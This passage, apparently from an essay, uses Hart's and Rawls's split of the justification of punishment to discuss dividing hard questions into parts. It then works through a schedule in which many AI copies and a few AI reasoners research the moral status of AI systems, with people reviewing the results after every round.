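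Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham justified punishment by the future wrongs it prevents, while retributivists thought guilty people deserve to suffer. If the purpose is prevention, the state could seemingly punish an innocent person whenever doing so would prevent enough wrongs. Bentham replied that threats of punishment can't deter the innocent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that punishing an innocent person could still deter others.

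John Rawls and H.L.A. Hart each divided the question of punishment in two, as Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*. They asked why a society should have a practice of punishment at all, and separately whom it may punish. Someone can then hold that punishment exists to prevent wrongs and also that only the guilty should suffer it. Researchers can study how many crimes punishment prevents while philosophers consider what makes a person guilty. Hart also separated the question of which conduct the law may punish from how severely it should punish that conduct. Feinberg, in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, quotes him calling these questions "distinct and independent".

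Even this split did not fully separate the parts. Rawls thought the good the whole practice does could justify a rule protecting the innocent, which would make the second answer depend on the first. Hart thought the rule needed a value of its own. More than half a century after Rawls, Gardner thought Hart had missed Rawls's main point, so philosophers were still debating how separate the two questions are.

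This history is a serious objection to classifying questions in advance. A thousand philosophers collecting arguments for and against punishment might never have thought to divide the question, and it would have looked tangled by the tests. Once someone had divided it, much of the remaining work became easier to share.

Copies can look for useful distinctions in parallel, though, and people can then check whether the resulting parts do better on the five tests. A promising distinction might also let two opponents agree on one part of their dispute. There is no clear signal when a copy finds the right distinction, and nobody knows how often such a search would succeed.

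Simon suggests that people may understand the world because it divides neatly, or may think it divides neatly because they fail to notice the aspects that don't. The moral questions people have made progress on may likewise be unusually easy to divide, which would make them a poor guide to the rest.

### A mixed schedule for one question

Suppose people have a year to study the moral status of AI systems. They could alternate between broad and long work, using many copies to find material and a few reasoners to fit it together. One round might look like this:

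| Stage | Who does it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Search for evidence, cases and objections | 10,000 copies | 1 |
| Group the findings and remove duplicates | 100 copies | 1 |
| Work the findings into complete positions | 5 differently trained reasoners | 14 |
| Look for flaws in those positions | 10,000 copies | 1 |
| Group the criticisms | 100 copies | 1 |
| Read the results and choose what to examine next | People | 3 |

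Each round takes 21 days, so 17 rounds fit in a year. In the second round, the reasoners use the first round's criticisms to revise their positions.

If each of the 10,000 copies wrote one page, the results would fill Claude Fable 5.2's context window about seven times. The 100 sorting copies could each read 100 pages and keep the five most useful. The remaining 500 pages would take up about a third of the window, leaving a reasoner room to think about them together.

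The five reasoners should work alone during the 14 days so that one doesn't lead the others into the same mistake. They should also differ in how they reason. In Carl Shulman's plan for varied AI systems, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, the systems would differ in how much they value simple theories over a close fit with the evidence, and in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles. At Claude Fable 5.2's speed, each reasoner would write about 93 million words per round, or roughly three and a half years of human verbal thought. Over 17 rounds, each would produce about 60 years' worth.

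The number of rounds depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Days per round | Complete rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule above | 21 | 17 |
| 20,000 copies instead of 10,000 in the broad stages | 21 | 17 |
| The five reasoners write 750 tokens a second instead of 103 | 8.9 | 40 |
| People need 30 days instead of three | 48 | 7 |
| Faster reasoners, and people need 30 days | 35.9 | 10 |

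The copies do more than 99% of the thinking in the original schedule, but the five reasoners and the people take up 17 of the 21 days. By Amdahl's law, adding copies to the broad stages can't remove that wait. More copies could still improve each round by finding a rare objection that 10,000 copies had missed.

People could stop early if several rounds of criticism in a row changed none of the five positions. If the positions agreed, people would have some reason to trust them, though the reasoners might still share a mistake. If the positions differed, another round of the same kind would probably not help, and people could next look for a new way to divide the question.
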